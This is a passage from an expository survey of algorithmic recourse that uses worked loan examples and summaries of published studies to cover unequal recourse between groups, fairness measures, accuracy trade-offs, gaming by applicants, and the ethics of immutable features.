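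A higher error rate does not necessarily lose the lender money, though. Suppose the lender sets its threshold where it expects to break even. On average, it makes nothing from people at the threshold or from people it refuses. In the compliant case, its expected profit therefore stays the same, while half of the newly approved people repay their loans and the other half default and bear most of the harm. In the defiant case, the lender loses money too. Fokkema and colleagues recognise that their conclusions might change if lenders and applicants weighed mistakes differently.

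A lender that expects people to follow advice can also raise its threshold so that the same people get loans as before. In the defiant case, the error rate does not change, so applicants have done the extra work for nothing. In the compliant case, some applicants have to become safer borrowers to get their loans, which can make the decisions more accurate.

Raising the threshold leaves people few ways to qualify if a feature they cannot change counts against them. If the first lender raised its threshold from 0 to 3, Ana would lose her current approval but could regain it by opening an account and repaying one debt. Ben could reach 3 points only with the top income, a savings account and no debts.

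Fokkema and colleagues also ran experiments on real datasets, with ten classifiers and three methods of generating advice. On census records, the error rate rose in 28 of the 30 combinations. With logistic regression, it rose from 21–22% to 30–35%. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the results varied too much to show whether errors rose or fell. No real person followed any advice in these tests; a separate model estimated people's outcomes, assuming that everyone was compliant.

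Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse in its current form is not reliably beneficial. Their result depends on advice that stops at or near the threshold, as it does when a method searches for the easiest change. If people move from features with a 10% chance of repayment to features with a 95% chance, and actually become that likely to repay, the lender's error rate for them falls from 10% to 5%. The improvement-focused method sets a target of this kind. A higher target is also harder to reach, particularly for people whose fixed features already count against them. At the third lender, Ana can get at most one point above the threshold, so if safe advice had to clear it by two points, the lender could give her none.

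## Unequal recourse between groups

Two people with the same score can have very different chances of reversing a refusal. The third lender, which starts everyone at −5 points, refuses both Ana and a new applicant, Carla (not Clara, the 58-year-old). Carla is in income band 3 and has no savings account and no debts, but she once defaulted.

| | Ana | Carla |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed part | −5 | −8 |
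| Changeable part today | 0 | 3 |
| Score today | −5 | −5 |
| Best changeable part | 6 | 6 |
| Highest reachable score | 1 | −2 |

The two women have the same predicted risk, and both need five more points. Ana can still gain six, so she has recourse. Carla's score is low because of a default she cannot undo, and she can gain only three points because her income is already good and she has no debts to repay.

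If past defaults are more common in one group than in another, more of the first group's refused members will be in Carla's position, even if both groups have the same average score. Pennsylvania's sentencing instrument is an extreme case, because no man aged 21 to 25 could count as low risk.

### Measuring the difference

Let R be the people in a group who get an unfavorable decision from the model, and S the people in R who have recourse. Researchers compare groups in three main ways.

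| Measure | Definition | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Share with recourse | Number of people in S ÷ number in R | How hard the changes are |
| Average cost | Total cost of recourse for everyone in S ÷ number in S | Refused people who have no recourse |
| Cost at equal risk | The average cost for people in S with similar predicted risk | Refused people who have no recourse, and any bias in the predicted risk |

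Suppose the third lender refuses ten people in each of two groups. The first group has eight people exactly like Ana and two exactly like Carla, and the second has two like Ana and eight like Carla. Ana's easiest action takes four steps, so the average cost is 4 in both groups. Everyone scores −5, so the cost at equal risk is also 4 in both. Only the share with recourse differs, at 80% in the first group and 20% in the second.

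The average cost of recourse can fall when some people lose recourse. If two refused people have costs of 2 and 6, their average is 4. If a new model leaves the second person with no recourse, the average covers only the first person and falls to 2.

*Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups* (2023) deals with this by giving an infinite unfairness score when one group has recourse and the other has none. In one of its examples, about white people in their forties who had never married, getting married would have reversed the prediction for 70.5% of the women. The audit found no recourse for the men, but it only counted changes that worked for at least 70% of a group, so some of the men may still have had recourse. Another option is to calculate Kanamori and colleagues' recourse risk separately for each group, since it counts everyone for whom no action is easy enough, including those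 who have no action at all.

*Learning Models for Actionable Recourse* (2020) tests a training method meant to preserve recourse and compares the shares of white and non-white people who have recourse. On the Adult census data, ordinary models gave white people recourse more often, and the new method reduced the gap. On the COMPAS reoffending data, the method did not widen an existing gap, and on bail data there was no gap to begin with. The search for recourse used gradient descent, which can miss changes that work, so the true shares may be higher.

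All these measures depend on the cost function and the action set. Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues point out in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) that advice to retake a standardised test is easier to follow for students who can pay for tutoring. A measure that assigns everyone the same cost misses this difference, just as a shared action set hid the racial gap in Budde and colleagues' simulation.

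### Men and women in the German Credit data

Ustun and colleagues compared the cost of recourse for men and women in the German Credit data. They trained a logistic regression model without gender, so a man and a woman with the same features always got the same prediction. The cost still differed between refused men and women who had the same actual outcome and similar predicted risk.

One matched pair shows how this can happen. Both applicants turned out to be good customers and wanted 36 months to repay, but the man had asked for $15,857 and the woman for $7,432. Each could get approved by getting a telephone and taking a smaller, shorter loan. The man would have to accept $3,684 over 21 months, and the woman $912 over seven months. According to the model's published weights, reducing the loan adds 0.94 to his score but only 0.50 to hers, because she had asked for less and so, like Carla,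 has less room to improve. She has to make up the difference by repaying sooner.

Fixed features may also contribute to the gap. The model adds 0.39 to the score for being single and 0.69 for owning a house, and the researchers treated both as unchangeable. If fewer women than men in the data had these advantages, the women would need to get more of their score from other features.

The comparison shows that removing gender from a model does not guarantee equal recourse. It is weak evidence of the size of the gap among borrowers in general, because dividing 1,000 people by decision, gender, outcome and risk must have left few people in each comparison. The researchers present the results as charts and report no test of whether the differences could be due to chance.

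### Equalising the distance to the threshold

Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, proposed training a classifier to treat groups equally in this respect. They measure recourse as the distance from a person's features to the nearest point the model would approve. The classifier should predict accurately while satisfying:

**|average distance for refused people in group 1 − average distance for refused people in group 2| ≤ ε**

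They built this into a support vector machine, a classifier trained to leave a wide margin between the two classes. Moving the boundary changes who is refused, so the method retrains the classifier repeatedly, each time using the refusals from the previous round. The table shows how much this reduced the gap on the training and test data.

| Dataset | Groups | Linear: training | Linear: test | Curved: training | Curved: test |
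|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Men, women | 80% | 0% | 91% | 23% |
| Credit card default | Married, other | 52% | 29% | 51% | 50% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | Men, women | 84% | 16% | 99% | 23% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Under 35, older | 90% | 9% | 100% | 55% |

Accuracy fell by no more than one percentage point, but most of the improvement disappeared on new people, especially with the linear classifier. For three of the datasets, the researchers used samples of 1,000 people and tested on only 200 of them. A second version is for models whose formula is unavailable. It estimates each distance with LIME and, in retraining, gives less weight to refused people who are far from approval. This version reduced the gap on test data by 14% to 100%, but accuracy sometimes fell by about seven points.

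A more basic problem is that Gupta and colleagues' method leaves out the action set. Ana and Carla are both five points short, so they are the same distance from approval (5/√15, or about 1.29), and the method would treat them as having equal recourse. It could therefore equalise the average distance of two groups even if most people in one of them had no recourse.

Gupta and colleagues also considered leaving the classifier unchanged and choosing advice that required the same average effort from both groups. They rejected this because some people would be advised to make a harder change than necessary, and those people could always choose an easier one instead.

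This argument matters for newer methods that adjust the advice, such as *Fair Recourse for All* (Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues, 2026), which assumes the classifier is already fair and trains a second system to propose up to five changes that many people can use. The system learns by trial and error, with rewards for changes that are small, help many people and help two groups equally. In one version, the share of people who can succeed with at least one of the proposed changes must differ by no more than ten percentage points between the groups. In another, both groups must have the same number of changes that work for at least 60% of their members. These rules could stop an organisation from offering useful advice mainly to one group. However, they cannot give recourse to people like Carla, because the classifier stays the same, and one group may still find its options harder to carry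 out even if both groups have the same number.

### Fair predictions with unfair recourse

A classifier can make no mistakes and still give one group harder recourse. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that approves credit cards for people with above-average income, a rule that predicts perfectly who should get one. Two groups have the same average income, but incomes in one group are twice as spread out. The bank approves half of each group, so the rule passes common tests of fair prediction. But if incomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in one group and 2 in the other, refused people are on average 0.80 below the threshold in the first group and 1.60 in the second.

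Recourse can also be equal when predictions are unfair. A model might refuse far more people in one group but leave the refused members of both groups equally close to approval.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues argue that measures of fair recourse should account for how features affect one another. Their group measure replaces distance with the cost of the easiest intervention under a causal model, and compares the average for each group. For their individual measure, the analyst keeps a person's background terms the same, changes their group in the causal model, and recalculates every feature that group membership affects. Recourse is fair to that person if its cost would have been the same in the other group.

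Even if refused people in two groups need the same effort on average to gain approval, individuals might have been treated differently had they belonged to the other group. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each person has a high or low income, and the same toss would have had the opposite effect had the person belonged to the other group. Half of each group is refused, and those refused need the same effort to gain approval, so the groups look equal. Yet everyone refused would have been approved as a member of the other group.

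One way to guarantee fairness to individuals is to use only features that group membership does not affect, provided that people in both groups can take the same actions with the same effort. Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested this on simulated data in which features affected one another.

| Support vector machine trained on | Accuracy | Gap in average distance | Gap in average causal cost | Largest individual gap |
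|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features, including group | 89.5% | 1.18 | 0.44 | 2.11 |
| All features, with Gupta and colleagues' method | 66.8% | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| Features that group does not affect | 67.4% | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Those features, plus background terms for the others | 89.6% | 1.07 | 0.70 | 0.00 |

Equalising distance lowered accuracy by almost 23 points here, far more than in the experiments by Gupta and colleagues. The last classifier was both accurate and fair to individuals, but it used the true background terms, which nobody can observe in practice. Its group gap of 0.70 is odd. The simulation assigned people to groups at random, so in a large population a classifier that is fair to every individual should have no group gap. The figure presumably reflects which 50 refused people the researchers picked from each group, so the group columns are only approximate.

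They also studied 80 people from the Adult data whom a model predicted to have low incomes, ten from each combination of sex, age group and nationality (American or not). The average cost of recourse differed by as much as 33.3 between these combinations. The largest individual gap was for an older non-American woman who worked 25 hours a week. She was advised to work 92 hours, at a cost of 67.0. If she had been an American man of the same age, she would have been advised to earn a professional degree, at a cost of 5.5.

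These costs depend heavily on units. The woman's cost of 67 is the number of extra hours she would have to work, while each level of education counts as one step. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the advice differed between groups, but the figure of 33.3 does not measure how much harder recourse was for one group.

### Changing conditions instead of the classifier

Some people object that equalising recourse lowers the bar for disadvantaged groups. Gupta and colleagues reply that this assumes the bar was in the right place. That is a good answer if the model underestimates a group, but not in the credit card example, where the model makes no mistakes and any other threshold would create some. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that changing the classifier in that example would equalise recourse perfectly only if it approved everyone or no one.

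They suggest changing people's circumstances instead. In their example, everyone in the more spread-out group whose income is more than 1.5 below the threshold receives a subsidy of 1.5. The subsidy alone doesn't lift anyone over the threshold, so the bank's decisions stay the same and remain accurate. But the average shortfall among refused people in that group falls from 1.60 to about 0.92, and the gap between the groups shrinks from 0.80 to 0.12.

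Using a subsidy instead of a constraint on the classifier also shifts the cost from the lender to the public, which seems fairer when the lender did not cause the inequality. However, the example assumes that policymakers know the causal model and can direct money to the right people.

A badly chosen subsidy could widen the gap. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) analyses a subsidy that pays part of the cost of recourse. A full subsidy closes the gap because everyone takes recourse, but the effect of a partial subsidy depends on how costs are distributed. If a small subsidy makes recourse affordable for most of one group but hardly anyone in the other, the gap will grow before it shrinks.

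Money also cannot help someone like Carla, who would be refused no matter what she changed. Better support might prevent other people from defaulting, but only a change to the model can give her recourse.

### Counting how many people a model refuses

Average cost has another weakness, because it ignores how many people need recourse. Barrainkua and colleagues give the example of two groups of equal size in which a model refuses 100 people from one and 1,000 from the other. If the average cost is the same, the usual measure finds no inequality, although ten times as many people in the second group have to change something. They propose two measures that take this into account:

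**cost across the group = share of the group refused × average cost among those refused**

**social burden = share of qualified people refused × average cost among those refused**

The second formula averages only over qualified people, meaning those who would repay. They should not have to change anything, so an ideal model has a social burden of zero. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a similar measure that combines the cost of recourse with the rate at which a model wrongly refuses people.

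Multiplying by the share refused also prevents the measure from rising just because the lender approves more people. Suppose a model refuses three members of a group of ten, and their costs are 1, 1 and 4. If the lender approves the two whose cost is 1, the average cost among the refused doubles from 2 to 4, although nobody is worse off. The cost across the group falls from 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 to 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. Neither formula has a meaningful value for people without recourse, so an auditor still has to report their share separately.

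### Equality by making recourse harder

A lender can close a gap in recourse between two groups without helping anyone, by making recourse harder for the group that had it easier. Barrainkua and colleagues raise this objection to every measure based on gaps. It applies to the constraint Gupta and colleagues use, which limits only the difference between the two groups' averages. Gupta and colleagues report how far the gap fell, but not whether recourse became easier for the worse-off group or harder for the other.

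Barrainkua and colleagues suggest looking at the burden on the worst-off group as well as the gap between groups. Their training method, MISOB, gives more weight to qualified people whom the current model refuses, in proportion to their cost of recourse, and then retrains the model. It does not require data on race or gender. They tested it with a neural network on the Adult data, where "qualified" means having a high income, and compared it with a method that adjusts decisions so that qualified people in each group are equally likely to be approved. The table shows results for one of three ways of generating recourse, averaged over ten runs.

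| Groups | Method | Social burden of worst-off group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Ordinary training | 4.56 | 0.03 |
| Race | Equal approval of qualified people | 4.96 | 0.61 |
| Race | MISOB | 3.01 | 0.85 |
| Gender | Ordinary training | 4.73 | 0.54 |
| Gender | Equal approval of qualified people | 24.46 | 13.98 |
| Gender | MISOB | 2.59 | 0.33 |

For race, MISOB increased the gap from 0.03 to 0.85 even though every group's burden fell. An auditor looking only at the gap would have preferred the ordinary model, which was worse for every group. For gender, the method that equalised approval did so by approving almost nobody of either sex, and the burden on the worst-off group rose about fivefold, though this figure varied enormously between runs. Accuracy stayed between 80% and 82% throughout, so checking it alone would not have revealed these changes.

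The objection is a strong reason not to use the gap as the only target, but a weaker reason to ignore it, because the gap can still show that one group needs attention. Relative difficulty also matters more when places are limited. If an employer has ten jobs to fill, making it easier for one group to qualify reduces everyone else's chances, so an advantage for the better-off group can directly harm the other. A lender that can approve everyone who qualifies cannot use limited places to justify making recourse harder for anyone.

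### Who pays for reliable advice

Advice that still works after a lender updates its model usually requires larger changes, and *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* reports that the extra change required is greater for some groups than for others. For the advice to hold under many possible models, a person has to move to a region of the data where good outcomes clearly outnumber bad ones. These regions tend to reflect how the majority behaves, so people from smaller groups may have further to move.

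The paper tests this on 39 datasets. In each run, the researchers train a model on half the data and generate advice for people it rejects. They then train 100 replacements on the other half, keep those that perform about equally well, and check how often the advice still works. They repeat this with three methods of generating reliable advice, four settings for each, three types of model and five ways of splitting the data, for 7,020 runs in total. In most of the datasets with information about groups, more reliable advice correlated with a larger gap between groups in the effort needed to follow it. Under some settings, the gap kept widening after the advice had become as reliable as it could be. Because these are correlations, they do not show how much extra effort any one group would need to make for a given gain in reliability.

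*Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) similarly found that, with sets of 24 competing linear models, its method generally produced larger gaps between two groups' success rates than the average gap for single models.

*Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* proposes that lenders take on some of this burden. A lender often trains several equally good models before choosing one, and it could choose the one that honours the most past advice. If a person's advice works under a randomly chosen model with probability *p*, the chance that it works under at least one of *k* independently chosen models is:

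**1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

With *p* at 0.5 and ten models, this is 99.9%. But the lender can use only one model for everybody, and the best model for one applicant may not work for another. In the experiments, choosing among ten models still made advice more reliable without requiring larger changes from people. The benefit was greatest when the advice already had a moderate chance of working, and close to nothing when hardly any of the models would approve someone who followed it. If every candidate model deducts at least two points for a past default and otherwise scores people as the third lender does, Carla has no recourse whichever model the lender picks.

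## Whether people are owed a way to change a decision

Researchers who measure recourse usually assume that a model ought to provide it. A lender might disagree, and say that it owes applicants an accurate decision and an honest reason but not a route to a different answer. The case against that lender has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People should have some control over decisions that shape their lives.
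2. A refusal that no permitted change can reverse takes that control away.
3. The cost of restoring control is acceptable.
4. Models used in lending, hiring and public services should therefore provide recourse.

Ustun and colleagues argue that without recourse, a person refused a loan will keep being refused for as long as the lender uses the model, and cannot influence a decision that affects their livelihood. They add that people already see a lack of autonomy as a source of injustice in automated decisions.

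### Why control matters

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020) defend the first premise more fully in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, starting from the fact that people make long-term plans. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a better-paid job, and the job to support a family. A refusal disrupts the whole plan, and people who cannot expect to recover from such setbacks have little reason to plan at all. One decision can have wide effects. In a New Jersey study they cite, 42% of people whose driving licences the state had suspended reported losing their jobs. Almost half of those found no other work, and 88% of those who did find work earned less.

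Venkatasubramanian and Alfano borrow an idea from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that some goods are valuable because they deliver a benefit across many possible situations. A friend, for example, would still help you if your luck changed. Recourse similarly matters to people who may never need it, provided they know it is there. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano use the word more broadly than Ustun and colleagues do. For them, recourse includes getting errors corrected, and an ability that nobody has told Ben about would not be enough. They also make a Kantian argument that human dignity rests on the capacity to choose goals and direct one's own life, and that people can exercise this capacity under a set of rules only if they know what would produce a different result.

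Both arguments show that recourse is valuable, but not that anyone owes it. Friendship is also valuable in Pettit's sense, yet no particular person owes it to Ben. The argument from dignity comes closer to establishing an obligation, but a lender could partly meet that obligation by publishing clear rules, even if some people can never satisfy them. Someone who learns at 18 that poor eyesight rules out becoming a pilot can still plan another career.

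The case for recourse is therefore strongest when a refusal blocks something that almost any plan requires and the person cannot apply elsewhere. An applicant for a public benefit usually has only one place to apply. Ben can try another lender, so a refusal he cannot change from one lender removes less of his control, unless all lenders penalise the same entry on his credit report.

### Predictions that arguably should not change

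Suppose a platform's classifier removes an advert for a fraudulent investment. The advertiser can change every word of the advert, so by the definition used for loans he has recourse if any rewording would be accepted. Here that would be a fault in the classifier, which ought to reject every version that still leads to the fraud. The first premise can accommodate this case, because the advertiser can reasonably ask only for control through changes that remove the reason for the refusal, such as advertising something honest. If the platform instead banned him permanently because of the country he was born in, his complaint would resemble Ben's.

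Scores that predict reoffending are a harder case, because what is being scored is a person and not an advert. Under Pennsylvania's sentencing instrument, no man aged 21 to 25 can count as low risk. Age does predict crime. *Against Immutability* (Clarke, 2015) cites a study in which 18-year-old men with no arrests later had arrest rates very close to those of past offenders aged 24. A court that wants accurate forecasts has reason to use age, and it would not want defendants to lower their scores through superficial changes.

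But people can also have control before a decision is made. A defendant could have avoided the convictions that raise his score, but he could not have avoided being 22. A longer sentence based on his age therefore burdens him for something he never controlled, even if the forecast is accurate. Accuracy does not settle the matter in hiring either. Clarke notes that employers who reject people with old convictions do not argue for rejecting young people, although youth also correlates with crime.

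These cases are compatible with a weaker version of the first premise, that people should have some chance to affect an important decision through relevant conduct. Ben may have had such a chance before he defaulted. Whether one past chance is enough depends partly on what is wrong with judging people by things they cannot change.

### Whether immutability makes a refusal wrong

American courts have often explained discrimination law as protection for immutable characteristics. In *Frontiero v. Richardson* (1973), four Supreme Court justices reasoned that sex, like race, is an accident of birth, and that legal burdens should bear some relation to individual responsibility. If that is why discrimination is wrong, using a model that refuses people because of any fact they cannot change seems wrong for the same reason.

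Clarke argues that immutability is a poor test. Her discussion of religion, intelligence and criminal records shows that whether people can change a trait, whether they chose it and whether it is relevant are separate matters. The table applies these distinctions to four cases, including the pilot's eyesight, which Venkatasubramanian and Alfano discuss.

| Characteristic | Can the person change it? | Did they choose it? | Is it relevant? |
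|---|---|---|---|
| Race | No | No | Not to a loan or almost any job |
| Religion | Yes | Often | Rarely |
| Poor eyesight, for a pilot | Sometimes, with risky surgery | No | Yes |
| An old conviction, for a job | Rarely | Usually | Depends on the crime, the job and the time since |

The law protects religion even though people can change it, and employers are allowed to select for intelligence even though it may be innate. A criminal conviction is nearly impossible to erase, but the person usually chose to commit the crime. Under the theory that immutable traits deserve protection, people with convictions are therefore protected if "immutable" means unchangeable, but not if it means unchosen.

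Many courts have adopted a newer version of the theory to deal with such cases, especially in lawsuits about sexual orientation. It protects traits so central to a person's identity that nobody should have to give them up. This fits religion well, and it may explain why an action set should not include marrying to get a loan. It doesn't protect Ben, since nobody regards a default as central to who they are. Clarke thinks it could harm people with criminal records, because describing a record as part of someone's character supports employers who believe that offenders never change.

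One could defend the older theory by adding that intelligence is often relevant to a decision while race usually is not. Clarke answers with a remark by the constitutional scholar John Hart Ely: "At that point there's not much left of the immutability theory, is there?" Relevance, rather than immutability, would then explain why the two are treated differently. She also objects that a theory built on responsibility is harsh because it offers no second chance to people, possibly including Ben, whose disadvantage is their own fault.

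Clarke writes about employment law, but her main point also applies to models. Both of Ben's original lenders use the same default, which he cannot change, yet he has recourse at the first and none at the second. Using an immutable feature therefore does not by itself deprive him of control. The pilot example also shows that not every fixed refusal is wrong.

Immutability still matters because it makes mistakes last. If the second lender is wrong about Ben, he can never get the loan that would let him prove the lender wrong. A lender that relies on a permanent fact should therefore have better evidence that the fact is relevant, and keep checking that it still is.

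### What recourse costs in accuracy

Developers can sometimes provide recourse to more people with little or no loss of accuracy, since Kothari and colleagues found that almost equally accurate models can leave different shares of people without it. In their invented example of 150 borrowers, however, providing recourse required a less accurate model. Developers can also train a model to offer more recourse, as Kanamori and colleagues did with decision trees.

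*Learning Models for Actionable Recourse* does this for neural networks and other differentiable models, whose scores vary smoothly with their inputs. Training normally adjusts a network in small steps to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its scores are from the true outcomes. The method adds a second loss:

**ℓ(g(x), y) + λ · [the smallest value of ℓ(g(x + δ), 1) over all permitted changes δ]**

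Here *g* is the network's score, *y* is the true outcome (1 if it was good) and ℓ is the loss. The second part is small if at least one permitted change would bring the person close to approval. The developer sets λ, the weight on recourse. Adversarial training, a common way to make networks more stable, trains a network to keep its prediction when someone alters the input slightly. This method instead trains the network so that some alterations turn a refusal into an approval. Finding the best change for everyone at every step would take too long, so the method treats the network as linear near each person's features and solves that simpler problem.

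In the main experiments, each permitted feature could change by at most 0.75 standard deviations. The table compares ordinary training (λ = 0) with recourse training (λ = 0.8) when gradient descent is used to search for changes.

| Dataset | Changeable features | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: recourse | Refused people with recourse: ordinary | Refused people with recourse: recourse training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
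| Adult | Education, working hours | 83.0% | 78.7% | 21.0% | 49.6% |
| COMPAS | Prior offences | 66.7% | 56.5% | 57.9% | 100% |
| Bail | Education, prison rule violations | 64.3% | 62.9% | 31.7% | 100% |
| German Credit | Age, loan amount | 60.0% | 52.7% | 80.4% | 86.4% |

The paper says that the method works "without noticeably reducing accuracy", which is hard to reconcile with a ten-point fall on COMPAS. The published error rates imply that the share of people the network rated high-risk fell from about 28% to about 2%. A rule that rated everyone low-risk would have been about as accurate. The 2% still rated high-risk had no real recourse, because the only action the method permitted was to reduce their number of prior offences, in one example from 2 to 0.667.

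The Adult result is better evidence. Both networks rejected about two-thirds of people, so the second network's advantage did not come from approving more of them. With the second network, recourse more than doubled and accuracy fell by about four points.

A developer who wants a guarantee can also adjust the threshold until, with 95% confidence, at least 95% of people are either approved or have recourse. Approving everyone would meet this condition, so the guarantee is useful only if the model still predicts well. On the Adult data, the guarantee lowered the ordinary network's F1 score, a measure of how well it identifies people with high incomes, from 0.70 to 0.40. The score of the network trained for recourse fell less, from 0.64 to 0.53.

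*Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that aims to make models depend less on features people cannot change. During training, the method generates counterfactuals and penalizes the network when they look different from real people who had the desired outcome. If a feature such as age is frozen, the method gives the real person the same age as the counterfactual before comparing them, so a difference in age carries no penalty. The network then has to make its counterfactuals realistic through the other features, which should make it rely on those more. Altmeyer and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions about how the data are distributed, this lowers a linear classifier's relative sensitivity to the frozen feature.

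The method was tested on nine datasets. With some features frozen, the average change needed to get a different prediction was about 18% smaller than with ordinary training. Results were less consistent on the four real tabular datasets, where the frozen feature was age.

| Dataset | Sensitivity to age: ordinary | Sensitivity to age: new method | Size of change needed | Successful searches: ordinary | Successful searches: new method |
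|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.74 | 0.48 | 4% smaller (not significant) | 99% | 70% |
| California housing | 0.05 | 0.04 | 44% smaller | 100% | 100% |
| Credit card default | 0.20 | 0.00 | 18% larger | 100% | 74% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.16 | 0.71 | 66% smaller | 100% | 97% |

On the credit card data, the network stopped using age, but recourse became harder and the search found it less often. On Give Me Some Credit, the required changes shrank by two-thirds while sensitivity to age rose more than fourfold. Reducing a model's reliance on an immutable feature evidently does not always make recourse easier. Altmeyer and colleagues report that accuracy fell substantially on Give Me Some Credit but was largely unaffected elsewhere. They attribute the failed searches to the removal of small but unrealistic changes, and expect longer searches to succeed more often.

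These results support a limited duty more clearly than a duty to give everyone recourse. A lender with two equally accurate models has little excuse for choosing the one that leaves more people without recourse. Giving everyone recourse could be expensive, and a lender could do it in a way that is nearly worthless to applicants, so any duty would need to limit how difficult the recourse can be. For example, if the second lender deducted six points for a default instead of seven, Ben would have recourse, but only by reaching the top income band, opening an account and clearing all his debts.

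### Gaming and the lender's interests

Ustun and colleagues acknowledge that developers may want to use immutable features because applicants cannot easily manipulate them. Ben cannot undo a default, but he can open an empty savings account the day before he applies. If many applicants do the same, having a savings account will no longer help the lender predict who will repay.

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano reply that whether a change is manipulation depends on whether the feature ought to matter. They mention a real hiring tool that favoured applicants called Jared. Someone who changed his name to Jared would be manipulating the tool, but the fault would lie in the tool's use of names. A Black applicant who changes her name so that an employer takes her CV seriously may be fully justified.

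This answer works well where a model is plainly unfair, but less well for the savings account, which may be a reasonable sign of steady finances until people open accounts just to get approved. The lender can limit this problem by recommending only changes that make repayment more likely, if it knows which ones do. Gaming is therefore mainly a reason to choose features and advice carefully. It justifies a refusal that applicants cannot reverse only when nothing they can change would give the lender reliable information.

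Lenders may also object to the expense, since Ben might improve his record on one lender's advice and then borrow from a competitor. A rule that applied to every lender would weaken this objection, because each would also receive applicants whom others had advised. But a lender that didn't want to help could still comply badly. Altmeyer and colleagues warn that a model's owner could use their method to base explanations on features, such as education, that disadvantaged people find harder to change.

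Venkatasubramanian and Alfano propose that institutions honour the advice they give. The advice would remain valid indefinitely or until a stated date, even if the model changed, much as American law forbids punishing someone under a rule made after the act. Alternatively, the person could benefit from the milder of the old and new rules. Either approach would protect people's plans, but the lender would bear the risk that economic conditions worsen, which would give it a reason to set short deadlines. An employer with one vacancy could promise an applicant that she would pass the screening, but not that she would get the job.

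### Making disadvantage the individual's task

Recourse requires the person who was refused to make the changes. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano recognise that this could distract from the insecurity that makes a single refusal so damaging, and add to the work of people who have the least time and money. It could also encourage self-blame. If a would-be pilot's only option is risky eye surgery, recommending it implies that he has only himself to blame if he declines the surgery.

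Clarke cites an experiment with employers in Milwaukee that shows how little individual effort can sometimes achieve. Black and white testers applied for jobs with identical CVs, except that some reported a criminal record.

| | No criminal record | Criminal record |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants called back | 34% | 17% |
| Black applicants called back | 14% | 5% |

A Black applicant who cleared his record would still have had a worse chance than a white applicant with a record. People made these decisions, but a model trained to imitate them could learn the same pattern, and no advice about records would correct it.

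Venkatasubramanian and Alfano answer that society can reduce insecurity and improve recourse at the same time. They add that the privileged already have recourse. Wealthy people hire lawyers to cancel parking tickets, and powerful people use their connections to get their children into university. Refusing to build recourse into models would leave those advantages in place. This is a strong argument against abandoning recourse, but it supports only recourse that poorer people can use. *From Explanation to Recommendation* proposes judging recourse by the capability approach, a theory of justice concerned with what people are actually able to do and be. By that standard, an option Ben could never afford would have little value.

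Two of Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's practical proposals help. The first would let a relative, lawyer or court-appointed representative act for someone who cannot manage alone. The second would set a limit on how difficult a change can be. If even the easiest change exceeds that limit, the letter would still describe it but warn that it is probably too onerous. Counting those letters would show where many people face burdens that advice cannot fix, and where the institution or the government should act instead.

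### Other remedies

Remedies other than recourse could also help someone like Ben. The table shows what several of them would do for him at the second lender if the rest of the scoring stayed the same. He now has 2 − 2 − 7 = −7 points there and needs 0.

| Remedy | Result for Ben | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deduct three points for a default instead of seven | Approval after he opens an account and repays one debt | May reduce accuracy |
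| Drop the default from the model | Approval now | Loses information, and other features may replace it |
| Let the default expire | Approval once it expires | He can only wait |
| Let him contest the record | Approval if the default is not his | No help if the record is accurate |
| Have a person review the case | Depends on the reviewer | May be inconsistent |

Dropping a feature is the simplest remedy, but it may not remove the feature's influence. A lender that deletes past defaults might still use the number of recent credit applications, which could be high because other lenders keep refusing people who once defaulted. Altmeyer and colleagues note that such proxies can be changeable in theory and still carry enough information to defeat the protection. Dropping every unchangeable feature can also leave a model unable to identify risky borrowers, as it did in one of Kanamori and colleagues'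 experiments. Some laws only delay the use of a fact. According to Clarke, eighteen American states had stopped certain employers from asking about criminal records on application forms by 2015, but those employers could still consider the records later.

Expiry suits facts that become less informative with time. Clarke cites research suggesting that some offenders who stay out of trouble for several years become about as unlikely to offend as people with no record, though how long this takes depends on their age and the crime. Expiry also requires nothing from people who have little time or money. Its weakness is enforcement. Commercial background checks sometimes include convictions that a court has ordered erased, so a record can still affect decisions after it has legally expired.

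Contestation and recourse work best together, because a lender often cannot tell which one an applicant needs. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano suggest a letter that covers both. It would list the features that would lead to approval, with a contact for applicants who already have them and a deadline for others to make the changes.

A human reviewer can consider facts that the model leaves out. In 2012, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission advised employers to consider the nature of the crime, the time since it and the nature of the job before rejecting someone for a conviction. A reviewer could similarly ask why Ben defaulted and what he has done since. But this would help him only if the reviewer had the authority to overrule the score. Such discretion also favours applicants with good lawyers or useful friends.
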